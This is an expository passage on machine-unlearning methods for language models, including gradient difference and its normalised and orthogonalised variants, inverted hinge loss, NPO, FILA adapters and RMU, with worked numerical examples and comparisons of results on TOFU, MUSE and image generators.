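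The weight at which the damage stops is $\lambda = g_f \cdot g_r / |g_r|^2$. With that weight, the step direction is

$$g_f - \frac{g_f \cdot g_r}{|g_r|^2}\, g_r = (3, 1) - 14\,(0.2, 0.1) = (0.2, -0.4),$$

which is the part of $g_f$ at right angles to $g_r$. Full protection of the retain loss therefore means giving up every part of the forget gradient that points along the retain gradient. What remains depends on the angle $\theta$ between the two. The forget loss rises by $\eta|g_f|^2 \sin^2\theta$, and here the gradients are nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.99.

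A step improves both losses only if

$$\frac{g_f \cdot g_r}{|g_r|^2} < \lambda < \frac{|g_f|^2}{g_f \cdot g_r}.$$

In the example, that range runs from 14 to about 14.3. In general, its upper end is $1/\cos^2\theta$ times its lower end, so with a cosine of 0.8 and the same lower end, the range would run from 14 to 21.9.

The range also changes during the run. If the retain gradient doubles to $(0.4, 0.2)$, the damage stops at $\lambda = 7$ instead of 14, so a weight fixed in advance can be too small at one step and too large at another.

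### Protection that comes late

Training has usually brought the retain loss close to a minimum before unlearning begins, so $g_r$ is small on average and the retain term has little effect at first, whatever its weight. In the KL variant, the retain term's gradient is exactly zero at the first step, so that step is pure gradient ascent on the forget loss.

A model with a single weight shows what happens next. Suppose the retain loss is $\tfrac{1}{2} h x^2$, where $x$ is the distance from the original weight and $h$ is the curvature, and suppose the forget term pushes with a constant force of 1. Each step is

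$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,(1 - \lambda h x).$$

The first step moves the weight by $\eta$ for any $\lambda$, because the retain term has no gradient at the starting point $x = 0$. With small enough steps, the forget and retain gradients cancel at $x = 1/(\lambda h)$, where the retain loss is higher by $1/(2\lambda^2 h)$. With $h = 1$, this increase is 0.5 for $\lambda = 1$ and 0.005 for $\lambda = 10$. A large $\lambda$ can keep the eventual damage very small, but the retain term corrects damage only after it appears.

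If $h = 0$, the retain loss does not depend on the weight, so nothing stops the forget term from changing it. A given retain set barely constrains a large model in many directions of weight space, and facts outside the retain set may depend on those directions.

Ramakrishna and colleagues observed this late protection when they ran unlearning for ten passes on a version of OLMo-7B, an open language model, fine-tuned on stories and biographies. Under GradDiff, scores on the retain set first fell sharply along with scores on the forget set, then began to rise again. They attribute the recovery to the growing influence of the retain term. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell considerably, although less than under the KL variant or pure ascent. After the seventh pass, a loss-based privacy attack like the one in MUSE did worse than chance on the forgotten biographies, a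 sign that unlearning had gone too far. All the methods ran at the same learning rate, so the ranking between GradDiff and the KL variant is weak evidence of which is better.

### Normalised gradient difference

If the right weight changes from step to step, a natural repair is to compute it from the current gradients. Jin, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, do this with normalised gradient difference (NGDiff). They scale both gradients to length 1 before subtracting:

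$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \left( \frac{g_r}{|g_r|} - \frac{g_f}{|g_f|} \right).$$

Apart from the overall size of the step, this is GradDiff with $\lambda = |g_f|/|g_r|$. This $\lambda$ is the geometric mean of the two ends of the range above, so it always lies inside the range when the gradients conflict. In the worked example, $\lambda$ is 14.14, so the retain loss falls by about 0.002η and the forget loss rises by about 0.032η. Jin and colleagues prove that, to first order, such a step never raises the retain loss or lowers the forget loss. It makes progress on both unless the gradients point in exactly the same direction, in which case the step is zero.

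This guarantee holds only for small steps, since a large step can overshoot the point where the retain loss is lowest. NGDiff therefore sets its own learning rate. Every ten updates, it measures the retain loss at the current weights, after a trial step forward, and after the same step backward. It fits a parabola through the three values and moves to the parabola's lowest point. If the losses are 1.00, 0.99 and 1.02, in that order, the lowest point is 1.5 trial steps ahead. The measurements use only the retain set, because the forget loss has no best value, and they add about 6.6% to the computation.

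The table shows results for forgetting 20 TOFU authors. The first number in each cell is the word overlap between the model's output and the forgotten text, and the second is its overlap with the right answers on the retain set. Before unlearning, both were about 1 for every model.

| Model | GradDiff, λ = 1/9 | GradDiff, λ = 1 | GradDiff, λ = 9 | NGDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.31 | 0.81 / 0.99 | 0.02 / 0.75 |
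| Falcon-1B | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.31 | 0.04 / 0.43 | 0.02 / 0.43 |
| GPT2-XL | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.25 | 0.03 / 0.38 | 0.05 / 0.79 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.01 / 0.32 | 0.81 / 0.85 | 0.00 / 0.72 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.41 / 0.52 | 0.95 / 0.94 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.01 / 1.00 |

Equal weights erased the target text from Llama-2-7B but left it almost intact in Mistral-7B, so no single λ would have suited both. NGDiff removed the target text from all five models and usually preserved far more of what was meant to stay, although on Falcon-1B it did no better than GradDiff with $\lambda = 9$. The comparison is coarse because it covers only three fixed weights, and the best weight for Llama-2-7B may lie between 1 and 9. On Phi-1.5, however, Jin and colleagues varied the weight across its whole range, and NGDiff still had the better trade-off.

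Most of the gain seems to come from the normalisation. With a learning rate tuned by hand, NGDiff kept 0.61 of the retained answers on Phi-1.5, compared with 0.75 with the automatic rate. For GradDiff at $\lambda = 1$, the automatic rate instead lowered the score on the retain set from 0.31 to 0.03.

Results on the MUSE news articles were less consistent. On Llama-2-7B, NGDiff cut verbatim overlap with the forgotten articles from 0.56 to 0.04 and lowered the utility score only from 0.65 to 0.56. On two smaller models, utility collapsed, from 0.37 to 0.001 on Phi-1.5 and from 0.39 to 0.03 on Falcon-1B. GradDiff with $\lambda = 9$ kept utility at 0.28 and 0.21 on the same models. Jin and colleagues write that NGDiff still performs well on these two models, which is hard to reconcile with its utility scores. The theory does not rule out such a collapse, because it covers only the loss on the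 current retain batch over a single small step. Low overlap with the forgotten text also counts as success in these tests, and there is no retrained model for comparison, so the tests cannot show whether NGDiff forgets too much.

### Gradient surgery and UNO

Another repair is to work on the angle between the gradients. Gradient surgery, which comes from research on training one model for several tasks, removes the conflicting part of a gradient before each step. In its original form for unlearning, it climbs along the part of $g_f$ at right angles to $g_r$, the direction $(0.2, -0.4)$ in the example. Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, found that this version still needs careful tuning to avoid collapse. They reversed the roles, so that the model descends on the retain loss along

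$$\bar g_r = g_r - \frac{g_r \cdot g_f}{|g_f|^2}\, g_f.$$

In the example this is $(-0.01, 0.03)$. A step against it lowers the retain loss by 0.001η and leaves the forget loss unchanged to first order. The method amounts to further training on the retain set that avoids relearning the forget set. Any forgetting must come from higher-order effects or from a model's tendency to get worse on data it is no longer trained on.

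Surgery has little to work with when the gradients are nearly parallel. UNO (unlearning via orthogonalization) therefore tries to turn them apart, by minimising

$$L_r + \beta \cos^2\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $g_r$ and $g_f$. To lower the second term, the method must know how each gradient will turn as the weights move. That information is in the Hessians $H_r$ and $H_f$, the matrices of second derivatives of the two losses. The gradient of $\cos^2\theta$ is

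$$\frac{2\, g_r \cdot g_f}{|g_r|^2 |g_f|^2} \left( H_r \bar g_f + H_f \bar g_r \right),$$

where $\bar g_f$ is the part of $g_f$ at right angles to $g_r$. A Hessian for a large model would be far too big to store, but software can compute its product with a vector directly, at a cost proportional to that of running the model. A further version, UNO-S, alternates UNO steps with surgery steps.

Mandal and Gottwald tested these methods on models that generate images. The simplest test was to stop a small network that generates handwritten digits from producing the digit 1. They timed each method until fewer than 2% of the generated digits were 1s. They measured quality by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when generated images resemble real ones more closely. The original model's FID was 20.7.

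| Method | Seconds to forget | FID afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.024 | 612.3 |
| Alternating ascent and descent | 0.025 | 266.9 |
| Gradient surgery (their version) | 1.016 | 23.0 |
| UNO | 0.055 | 21.8 |
| UNO-S | 0.041 | 21.8 |

Alternating ascent and descent is close to GradDiff with $\lambda = 1$, and it ruined the images. UNO took about three times as long per step as surgery but needed far fewer steps. When the task was to stop generating male faces on a celebrity face dataset, UNO finished in about half a second, while surgery still produced about 4% male faces after more than ten seconds.

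A third test trained a large image generator to replace golden retrievers with labradors. The cosine between the two gradients was about 0.8 before unlearning and fell during the run under all three methods, including surgery, which has no term for the angle. UNO was only slightly faster than surgery. The gradients never became fully perpendicular, and after three updates the angle term was a hundredth the size of the retain loss. Most of the run was therefore ordinary training on the images to keep, from a starting point that the first few steps had improved.

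Mandal and Gottwald also retrained the unlearned models on 20 forgotten images for 50 updates, to see whether the knowledge would return. After UNO, the digit model's gain on the forgotten class was 27% of the gain made by a model never trained on that class. The face model's gain was 136%, so it still held some of the information UNO was meant to remove. Each figure comes from a single run with 128 generated samples.

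These experiments don't show whether UNO would work on text. An image generator that trains only on the digits to keep must redistribute the probability it once gave to 1s, and here most of it went to 8s and 3s. A language model can train on other sentences for a long time without similar pressure to lose a particular fact. Mandal and Gottwald leave forgetting single sentences to later work.

### Where the objective leads

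These repairs improve the individual steps, but the objective may still have a poor minimum. Xie, Zhang and Li analysed this minimum for linear regression in *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (2026). In their setting, the developer has the original model, the forget set and a random sample of the retained data, and wants to recover the weights that fit all the retained data.

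A small case shows the problem. Suppose a model has one weight $w$ and predicts the same number for every example. Of its 100 training examples, 95 have the label 1 and the developer wants to keep them. The other five have the label 3. With squared loss, the original model learns the average, $w = 1.10$, and a retrained model would learn $w = 1$. GradDiff minimises

$$-(w - 3)^2 + \lambda (w - 1)^2,$$

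which gives

$$w = 1 - \frac{2}{\lambda - 1}$$

when $\lambda$ is greater than 1. For $\lambda$ of 1 or less there is no minimum and $w$ runs off without limit. At $\lambda = 2$ the answer is −1, at 11 it is 0.8, and at 101 it is 0.98. The developer needs a $\lambda$ above 21 just to get closer to the retrained model than the original model already was. The more weight the forget term has, the worse the answer.

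Xie and colleagues prove a general version. They require $\lambda$ to be large enough for the objective to have a single minimum. The distance between GradDiff's weights and the right ones is then at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{n}} + \frac{\sqrt{p/N_f} + \delta}{\lambda},$$

where $p$ is the number of weights, $n$ the size of the retained sample, $N_f$ the size of the forget set, and $\delta$ the distance between the weights that suit the retained data and those that suit the forget set. A larger $\lambda$ always lowers this bound. At best only $\sqrt{p/n}$ remains, which is the error a developer would get by discarding the original model and the forget set and fitting a new model to the retained sample alone.

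Their own method computes the forget gradient once, at the original weights, and makes a single correction scaled by the curvature of the retained data. In the small case the correction is $5 \times (3 - 1.10)/95 = 0.10$, which takes the weight from 1.10 to exactly 1. This is ascent with a correctly sized step, and it uses what the original model learned from all the retained data. With 50 weights, 20,000 retained examples, a sample of 2,000, 1,000 examples to forget and $\delta = 2$, the error bound is about 0.16 for GradDiff and 0.065 for the correction, ignoring constants.

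The experiments agree with the upper bound, which alone does not prove that GradDiff performs this badly. In simulations of that size, with $\lambda$ chosen by cross-validation, GradDiff's error was almost the same as that of fitting the sample alone. Xie and colleagues also predicted ratings from the text of Yelp reviews, treating the shortest and longest tenths of the reviews as data to forget. GradDiff and the fit to the sample both had large errors, while the correction came close to retraining. GradDiff took 25.6 seconds, mostly to choose $\lambda$, and full retraining took 0.44 seconds.

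The theorem describes the exact minimum, which unlearning runs on language models never reach. Those runs start from the original weights and stop after a few passes, so the model retains much of its original knowledge. Early stopping preserves this knowledge, since GradDiff's objective has no term that penalizes departure from the original model. The KL variant has such a term, but the theorem does not cover that variant.

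### No target for the forgotten probability

Like pure ascent, GradDiff doesn't specify what the model should output in place of the answers it removes. Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, demonstrated this with a small network that maps one number to another. The retain inputs were spread evenly between −3 and 3, and the forget inputs were clustered around 0. They trained the network so that its outputs on retain inputs had an extra peak near 0, as if it had learned the forget data. Successful unlearning would flatten that peak and leave the outputs evenly spread.

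They then trained the network with a GradDiff loss on the two output distributions. Its forget term rewards low density near 0, where the forget data lie, but doesn't specify where the density should go instead. The forget outputs moved away from the centre and clustered near the edges of the interval. Because both kinds of input share the same weights, moving the forget outputs can also distort the retain outputs. A KL penalty towards the original model kept the retain outputs steadier, but the forget outputs could still end up at the edges.

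Xu and Strohmer's alternative gives the forget outputs a target. It penalises any difference between the outputs on retain data alone and the outputs on retain and forget data together, which is zero only when the network treats both kinds of input alike. In the experiment, this removed the peak and left the outputs close to evenly spread. The experiment is one-dimensional and compares plots of the distributions, so it illustrates a mechanism but does not measure how often the problem occurs in language models. However, the loss used for language models also leaves the forget outputs without a target, since a retain set of other authors' biographies provides no new answer to a question about a forgotten author.

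## Bounded forget losses: the inverted hinge loss and NPO

The inverted hinge loss (IHL) and negative preference optimization (NPO) are the forget losses researchers most often run alongside GradDiff. They usually keep GradDiff's retain term and replace its ascent term with one of these losses, both of which are bounded below. Both losses depend only on the model's output probabilities, so neither is a hidden-layer method.

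Sungmin Cha and colleagues proposed IHL in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* to address three problems they saw with gradient ascent. It raises the logits of all the other tokens in the vocabulary, when raising one plausible replacement would be enough. Its loss is unbounded, so training can diverge. It also keeps updating every passage in the same way, although some need far fewer updates than others, and the extra updates damage the model's writing.

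### The inverted hinge loss

An ordinary hinge loss trains a classifier to score the true class above its strongest rival by some margin. IHL swaps the two. For a single token it is

$$L_{\text{IHL}} = 1 + p_y - p_r,$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the true token and $p_r$ that of the rival, the most likely of all the other tokens. The loss lies between 0 and 2, and it reaches 0 only if the rival has all the probability.

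The gradients follow from the derivative of softmax. Raising a token's own logit changes its probability at the rate $p_v(1 - p_v)$, and raising the logit of another token $u$ changes it at the rate $-p_v p_u$. Applying this to $p_y$ and $p_r$ gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{IHL}}}{\partial z_v} = \begin{cases} p_y\,(1 - p_y + p_r) & \text{for the true token,} \\ -p_r\,(1 + p_y - p_r) & \text{for the rival,} \\ p_v\,(p_r - p_y) & \text{for any other token.} \end{cases}$$

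The paper's main text gives the last line as $p_v(p_r - p_y - 1)$, while its appendix derives the form above. The extra −1 must be an error. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the gradients with respect to the logits must sum to zero, and with the −1 they do not.

In the three-token example, "fiction" starts with a probability of 0.90, "romance" with 0.09 and "poetry" with 0.01. The inverted hinge loss is 1.81, and its gradients with respect to the three logits are 0.171, −0.163 and −0.008. A step with a learning rate of 1 lowers the logit of "fiction" by 0.171 and raises that of "romance" by 0.163. Gradient ascent would lower the logit of "fiction" by 0.10 and raise that of "romance" by 0.09.

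IHL differs from ascent much more once the model has forgotten. With "fiction" at 0.01 and "romance" at 0.90, IHL pushes the logit of "fiction" down by only 0.019, where ascent would still push it down by 0.99. The push fades because the first gradient contains the factor $p_y$. For the same reason, IHL pushes only weakly on tokens that the model never predicted well. If the true token starts at 0.05 and its rival at 0.30, the push is 0.06, compared with 0.95 for ascent.

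IHL does less to address the first complaint than Cha and colleagues suggest. Suppose the true token has a probability of 0.90 and 100 other tokens share the rest equally, at 0.001 each. Ascent gives each of these 100 tokens 1% of the upward push. IHL gives about 2% to the token it selects as the runner-up and divides the other 98% among the remaining 99. IHL concentrates the push only when one alternative is already clearly more likely than the others, and in that case ascent mostly concentrates it too.

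The loss also keeps changing the model after another token has become more likely than the true one. In the later state, where "poetry" has probability 0.09, the next step raises the logit of "romance" by 0.099 and lowers that of "poetry" by 0.080. Most of the change now makes the model more certain of one wrong answer, whereas a retrained model would probably spread its probability over several genres.

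### NPO and its fading weight

NPO comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Zhang and colleagues treat each forget example as a rejected answer with no preferred partner and drop the missing half of the loss. What remains is

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta} \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p}{p^0}\right)^{\beta}\right),$$

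where $p$ is the probability that the current model gives the whole forgotten answer, $p^0$ is the probability that the original model gave it, and $\beta$ is a positive number chosen in advance. The loss cannot fall below zero. It requires the original model's probabilities for the forget set, which a developer can compute once and store.

Differentiating gives the gradient of $\log p$, exactly as in gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight:

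$$W = \frac{2\,p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta} + (p^0)^{\beta}}.$$

At the start $p = p^0$, so the weight is 1 and the first step is plain gradient ascent. As the answer becomes less likely than it originally was, the weight falls towards zero. NPO thus rescales each example's ascent gradient without changing its direction.

The setting $\beta$ controls how quickly the push fades. If a one-token answer has gone from 0.90 to 0.01, the weight is 0.02 with $\beta = 1$, 0.78 with $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.98 with $\beta = 0.01$. In the limit the weight is always 1, because any ratio raised to the power zero is 1, and NPO becomes gradient ascent. The loss itself shows the same thing. For small $\beta$, $(p/p^0)^\beta$ is about $1 + \beta \log(p/p^0)$, which makes the loss approximately

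$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log 2 + \log p - \log p^0.$$

The first and last terms do not depend on the current weights, and minimising $\log p$ is gradient ascent.

The weight fades faster on longer answers because $p$ is a product over all the tokens. If each of 20 tokens has dropped from 0.90 to 0.50, the ratio is about 0.000008, and the weight falls to 0.47 even with $\beta = 0.1$. All 20 tokens share that weight, whereas IHL weights each token separately.

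The table applies the three losses to "fiction", again treating the logits as the weights and using a learning rate of 1.

| Steps taken | Gradient ascent | IHL | NPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 5 | 0.684 | 0.303 | 0.699 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.045 | 0.104 |
| 20 | 0.000000000007 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| Next push on the logit after step 20 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Both bounded losses keep lowering the probability of the forget text, with no set stopping point, but they do so more and more slowly. A developer who stops training a few steps late therefore does much less harm than with an unbounded loss.

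Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU with Llama-2-7B-chat, training for ten passes and averaging over five random seeds. When the model had to forget 10 of the 200 authors, only the NPO methods got forget quality above the 0.05 threshold. For 20 authors, only NPO with a retain term did so while keeping most of the model's utility. When asked about forgotten authors, the model gave fluent but factually wrong answers, roughly as a retrained model does. The comparisons used each method's best pass, judged against the retrained model. This probably helped NPO less than gradient ascent, because NPO's forget quality levelled off and stayed high.

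Besides protecting utility, the retain term improved forget quality as its weight rose from 0 to 2, but forget quality had fallen by the time the weight reached 5. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the retain text preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts. With retain weights of 5 and 12, NPO passed the test even for forgetting 50% and 90% of the authors, with utility above 0.55.

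### GPT-Neo, LoRA and FILA

Cha and colleagues first tested IHL on the task Jang and colleagues had used for pure gradient ascent, which was to make GPT-Neo models forget 32 passages of 200 tokens. They added a retain set of Wikipedia text and repeated each test on five forget sets. A run ended when the model reproduced the passages no better than unseen text, or after 20 epochs. They compared training all the weights with training only LoRA adapters, which are small pairs of matrices added to a frozen model.

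The table shows results for the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss, and lower perplexity is better. It is measured here on held-out text of the kind GPT-Neo was trained on.

| Weights trained | Forget loss | Next tokens predicted correctly (%) | Nine classification tasks (%) | Four dialogue tasks (F1) | Perplexity | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | | 92.2 | 49.8 | 11.5 | 11.5 | |
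| All | GradDiff | 30.9 | 48.4 | 12.7 | 10.8 | 12.8 |
| All | IHL | 30.4 | 48.4 | 12.5 | 11.0 | 7.6 |
| LoRA | GradDiff | 31.4 | 45.0 | 9.7 | 31.8 | 19.3 |
| LoRA | IHL | 44.6 | 47.1 | 10.2 | 14.9 | 20.0 |
| LoRA with FILA | GradDiff | 23.2 | 44.2 | 5.5 | 54.5 | 7.8 |
| LoRA with FILA | IHL | 29.6 | 48.3 | 12.1 | 14.7 | 13.0 |

When all the weights were trained, bounding the forget loss made almost no difference to this model's abilities. It mattered far more on the smallest model, with 125 million parameters, where GradDiff raised perplexity from 17.8 to 54.2 and IHL left it at 18.1.

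GradDiff did badly with plain LoRA. The adapters here hold about 0.8% of the model's parameters, and each starts with one random matrix and one of zeros, so the first updates go in directions unrelated to the forget set. Forgetting then takes many passes or a higher learning rate, and because the updates from gradient ascent never fade, the extra training does more damage. IHL did less harm, but after all 20 passes the model still predicted 44.6% of the forget-set tokens, well above the other methods' roughly 30%. Part of IHL's better perplexity with plain LoRA is therefore due to incomplete forgetting.

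Cha and colleagues address this by initializing the adapters differently, with a method called Fisher-weighted initialization of low-rank adapters (FILA). They estimate each weight's Fisher information as the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. A large value means that small changes in the weight strongly affect the predictions. FILA divides the weight's value on the forget set by its value on the retain set, so a weight with 0.04 on forget text and 0.01 on retain text scores 4.

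FILA then finds the pair of small matrices $B$ and $A$ whose product best approximates the original weight matrix $W$, weighting errors more heavily in rows with high scores. Because each row has a single score, a standard matrix factorisation solves this problem exactly. The adapter starts as $BA$, and the frozen matrix becomes $W - BA$. They sum to $W$, so the model's behaviour is unchanged at first, but training now acts on the part of $W$ that matters most for the forget set.

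This made forgetting faster under both losses, but with opposite effects on the dialogue score. With IHL, FILA raised the score from 10.2 to 12.1, slightly above its level before unlearning. With GradDiff, FILA cut the number of passes from 19.3 to 7.8 but nearly halved the score, because the better starting point also sped up the collapse that this loss causes.

### Does IHL only forget less?

A weaker forget loss might keep the model intact only because it removes less. Cha and colleagues' TOFU results can be used to check this. They trained adapters of four ranks for five passes. The rank is the inner dimension of an adapter's two small matrices, and a higher rank allows more varied changes. The table shows results for forgetting 20 authors with Llama-2-7B. The first number in each pair is the average probability of the forgotten answers, and the second is model utility. The retrained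 model scored 0.15 and 0.63.

| LoRA rank | GradDiff | IHL | Forget quality of IHL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.92 / 0.62 | 0.87 / 0.64 | 0.000000000000004 |
| 8 | 0.47 / 0.56 | 0.77 / 0.65 | 0.00000000000003 |
| 16 | 0.06 / 0.44 | 0.52 / 0.65 | 0.0000006 |
| 32 | 0.00 / 0.38 | 0.11 / 0.63 | 0.00000001 |

From rank 8 upwards, IHL forgets less than GradDiff at the same rank, but it keeps more utility at similar levels of forgetting. GradDiff lowered the score on the forgotten answers to 0.47 with a utility of 0.56, while IHL lowered it to 0.52 with a utility of 0.65. The gap in utility is wider when that score is near the retrained model's 0.15, where GradDiff has a utility of 0.44 at rank 16 and IHL has 0.63 at rank 32. The bound therefore protects the model, and weaker forgetting explains only part of the difference in utility.

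IHL still failed the test of resembling a retrained model at every rank. It removed too little at low ranks and too much at rank 32, where the model's answers shared only 14% of their wording with the forgotten ones, compared with 40% for the retrained model. The probability of the right answer came close to its target, but the model's other behaviour on those questions did not match the retrained model's.

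Adding FILA produced one clear success on this task, at rank 4, where IHL with FILA reached a forget quality of 0.29 with utility at 0.63. At ranks 8, 16 and 32, its forget quality was below 0.0001 because the model had overshot the retrained one. On Phi-1.5B, a smaller model, only rank 16 passed. Cha and colleagues also noticed this rise and fall in forget quality. A bounded loss reduces the harm from stopping late, but a developer still needs another way to decide when to stop.

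GradDiff with FILA had a utility of 0.00 on both models, at every rank and for every number of authors forgotten. On Llama-2-7B at rank 16, it still scored 0.33 for forget quality when forgetting two authors, so this is another broken model that passed the test.

NPO also did worse in Cha and colleagues' experiments than in those of Zhang and colleagues, who introduced it. On the 20-author task with Llama-2-7B, its utility was about 0.45 and its forget quality never exceeded 0.0005. Cha and colleagues ran every method with the settings they used for their own, which included adapters and a learning rate ten times the one Zhang and colleagues had chosen. The result is therefore weak evidence about which loss is better.

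### Bounding the weights instead

Another option is to leave the ascent term alone and limit how far the weights can move. *Stable Forgetting* (Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that ascent's push on the logits does not fade. It proves that if the forget loss grows without limit, the logits must too. The logits are the product of the last weight matrix and its input activations. If those activations stay bounded, the last weights must grow without limit, and if the activations are unbounded, the gradients for those weights repeatedly become arbitrarily large. The proof covers pure ascent in a simple feedforward network, but the same growth appeared in the paper's GradDiff experiment with LoRA on Phi-1.5B. Over 1,000 updates, gradient norms reached about 100,000 and the norms of the feedforward parts rose to 280 times their initial values. The attention layers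 grew much less.

Their remedy passes the adapter's correction through a sine before adding it to the feedforward weights:

$$W = W_0 + \sin(\omega A B^{\top}),$$

applied to each entry separately, with $\omega = 100$. No entry of the correction can then exceed 1 in size, however long ascent runs, and the gradient norms stayed between 10 and 100.

For forgetting 20 authors with Phi-1.5B, Garg and colleagues report a forget quality of 0.94 and a utility of 0.52, equal to the retrained model's. That would far surpass IHL, but the result should be treated cautiously because the paper's figures are inconsistent. Elsewhere in the paper, five runs of the same setup average a forget quality of 0.72. For a version that uses tanh, another bounded function, the forget quality is 0.34 in one table and 0.024 in another. They also ran the sine method on Llama-3.1-70B, where the forget quality is 0.42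 to 0.48 in a table but 0.85 to 0.92 in the text. They did not run IHL or GradDiff at that size.

Garg and colleagues took their figures for the older methods from Cha and colleagues. Their contrast between IHL (utility of 0.51 on Phi-1.5B and 0.64 on Llama-2-7B, with forget quality near zero) and GradDiff with FILA (utility of zero) therefore repeats Cha and colleagues' result and does not independently confirm it. Garg and colleagues also list the IHL and GradDiff results as if all the weights were trained, though those runs used rank-4 adapters.

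In one of their more useful comparisons, they replaced the sine with other functions. With ReLU, which is unbounded, utility was 0.02. With tanh and the sigmoid, which are bounded, utility was 0.48 and 0.47, but forget quality was only about 0.025. Boundedness therefore seems to preserve utility, while the sine's much better forgetting probably has another cause. One possible cause is that a sine with a large $\omega$ turns a low-rank correction into a high-rank one, which gives the adapter more freedom.

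The second comparison combined the sine adapter with each forget loss in turn. IHL reached a forget quality of 0.73 and GradDiff 0.72, with equal utility, and the difference was well within chance. IHL seems to add little once the adapter is bounded.

### A comparison at equal utility

A fairer test would tune every method and compare only models that have kept about the same utility. Xiao, Mo and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on TOFU in *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning*, using LoRA for every method. For each method, they searched the settings, discarded any model with less than 95% of its original utility, and kept the model that forgot best. The table gives the base-10 logarithm of forget quality, averaged over the three sizes of forget set. The usual threshold of 0.05 is −1.3 on this scale.

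| Method | Phi-1.5B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −10.3 | −11.3 |
| GradDiff | −10.3 | −10.1 |
| IHL | −8.4 | −11.3 |
| GradDiff with FILA | −7.5 | −9.7 |
| IHL with FILA | −7.4 | −6.9 |
| IHL with ReGLU | −4.4 | −2.4 |

On Llama-2-7B, IHL with plain adapters was no closer to a retrained model than the original model was, and GradDiff did slightly better. On Phi-1.5B, IHL did better than GradDiff. These results do not fully match those of Cha and colleagues, whose rank-32 run on the 20-author task reached about −7.9 without losing utility. Xiao and colleagues' best run on that task scored −16.6. The two groups may have searched different ranks or learning rates.

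The last row is ReGLU, the method Xiao and colleagues propose. It starts the adapters in directions along which a layer's outputs vary a lot for forget text and little for retain text, and it penalises changes along the main directions of the retain text. ReGLU still uses IHL as the forget loss in that row, but on Llama-2-7B the average rises from −11.3 to −2.4. Initialising and regularising the adapters this way made far more difference than replacing gradient ascent with a bounded loss.

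## Moving hidden states: representation misdirection

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced with the WMDP benchmark, works on hidden states instead of output probabilities. It trains a model so that all dangerous text produces roughly the same meaningless vector partway through the network, while other text produces the same vectors as before.

### The loss, step by step

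The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model, picks a layer $\ell$ and draws a random unit vector $u$ with as many entries as a hidden state. The vector stays fixed throughout the run. Li and colleagues draw each entry between 0 and 1, so none is negative and independent draws point in similar directions. In 4,096 dimensions, two such draws have a cosine of about 0.75.

The developer also chooses a number $c$, the length that the hidden states of forget text should reach. For a forget passage of $n_f$ tokens, the forget loss is

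$$L_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{n_f} \sum_{t} \| h(t) - c\,u \|^2,$$

where $h(t)$ is the current model's hidden state for token $t$ at layer $\ell$. For a retain passage of $n_r$ tokens, the loss is

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \frac{1}{n_r} \sum_{t} \| h(t) - h_0(t) \|^2,$$

where $h_0(t)$ is the frozen model's hidden state for the same token. Training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{retain}},$$

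so $\alpha$ is the retain weight.

Li and colleagues train only the feedforward parts of layers $\ell-2$, $\ell-1$ and $\ell$. The loss doesn't depend on anything above layer $\ell$, which saves memory and computation. To remove both biosecurity and cybersecurity knowledge, they alternate between updates on text from each subject.

RMU uses Wikipedia text as its retain set. Harmless biology and computing texts had also been collected, but RMU did better with a retain set unlike the forget set, because training on closely related text could make the model relearn the forgotten material.

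The settings vary a lot between models. For Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with 32 layers, Li and colleagues used layer 7, $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 1200$. For the larger Yi-34B they used layer 15, $c = 300$ and $\alpha = 350$.

An earlier version of the method, called CUT, pushed hidden states in a direction meant to make the model behave like a novice in the subject. Li and colleagues then found that the gain came from increasing the norm of the hidden states, and that a random direction worked just as well.

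### An invented example with two numbers

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers and a forget token's state is $(4, -3)$, which has length 5. With $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $c = 20$, the target is $(12, 16)$. The difference is $(8, 19)$, so the squared distance is $64 + 361 = 425$.

If we update the hidden state directly, as if it were the weights, with a learning rate of 0.1, each step covers a fifth of the remaining distance to the target. The first step moves the state to $(5.6, 0.8)$ and lowers the loss to 272. After 10 steps the loss is 4.9, and after 20 it is 0.06. Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, this loss has a minimum of zero, and its gradient shrinks as the state approaches the target.

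The retain term needs a large weight because the distances it measures are small. If a retain token's state drifts from $(1, 2)$ to $(1.1, 1.9)$, the squared distance is 0.02, so with $\alpha = 1200$ the term adds 24 to the loss. As with the KL variant of gradient difference, this term's gradient is zero at the first step because the two models are still identical.

The two terms conflict when forget text and retain text look alike to the model. Suppose a forget token and a retain token have the same state $h_0$ at layer $\ell$, and that training can't separate them. The best compromise for both is

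$$\frac{c\,u + \alpha h_0}{1 + \alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 1200$, the shared state moves only 1/1201 of the way to the target. RMU therefore depends on the lower layers producing different states for the two kinds of text. A word's hidden state depends partly on the words before it, so "virus" can have different states in a weapons paper and an encyclopedia article, but they may not differ by much.

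### Why the length of the vector matters

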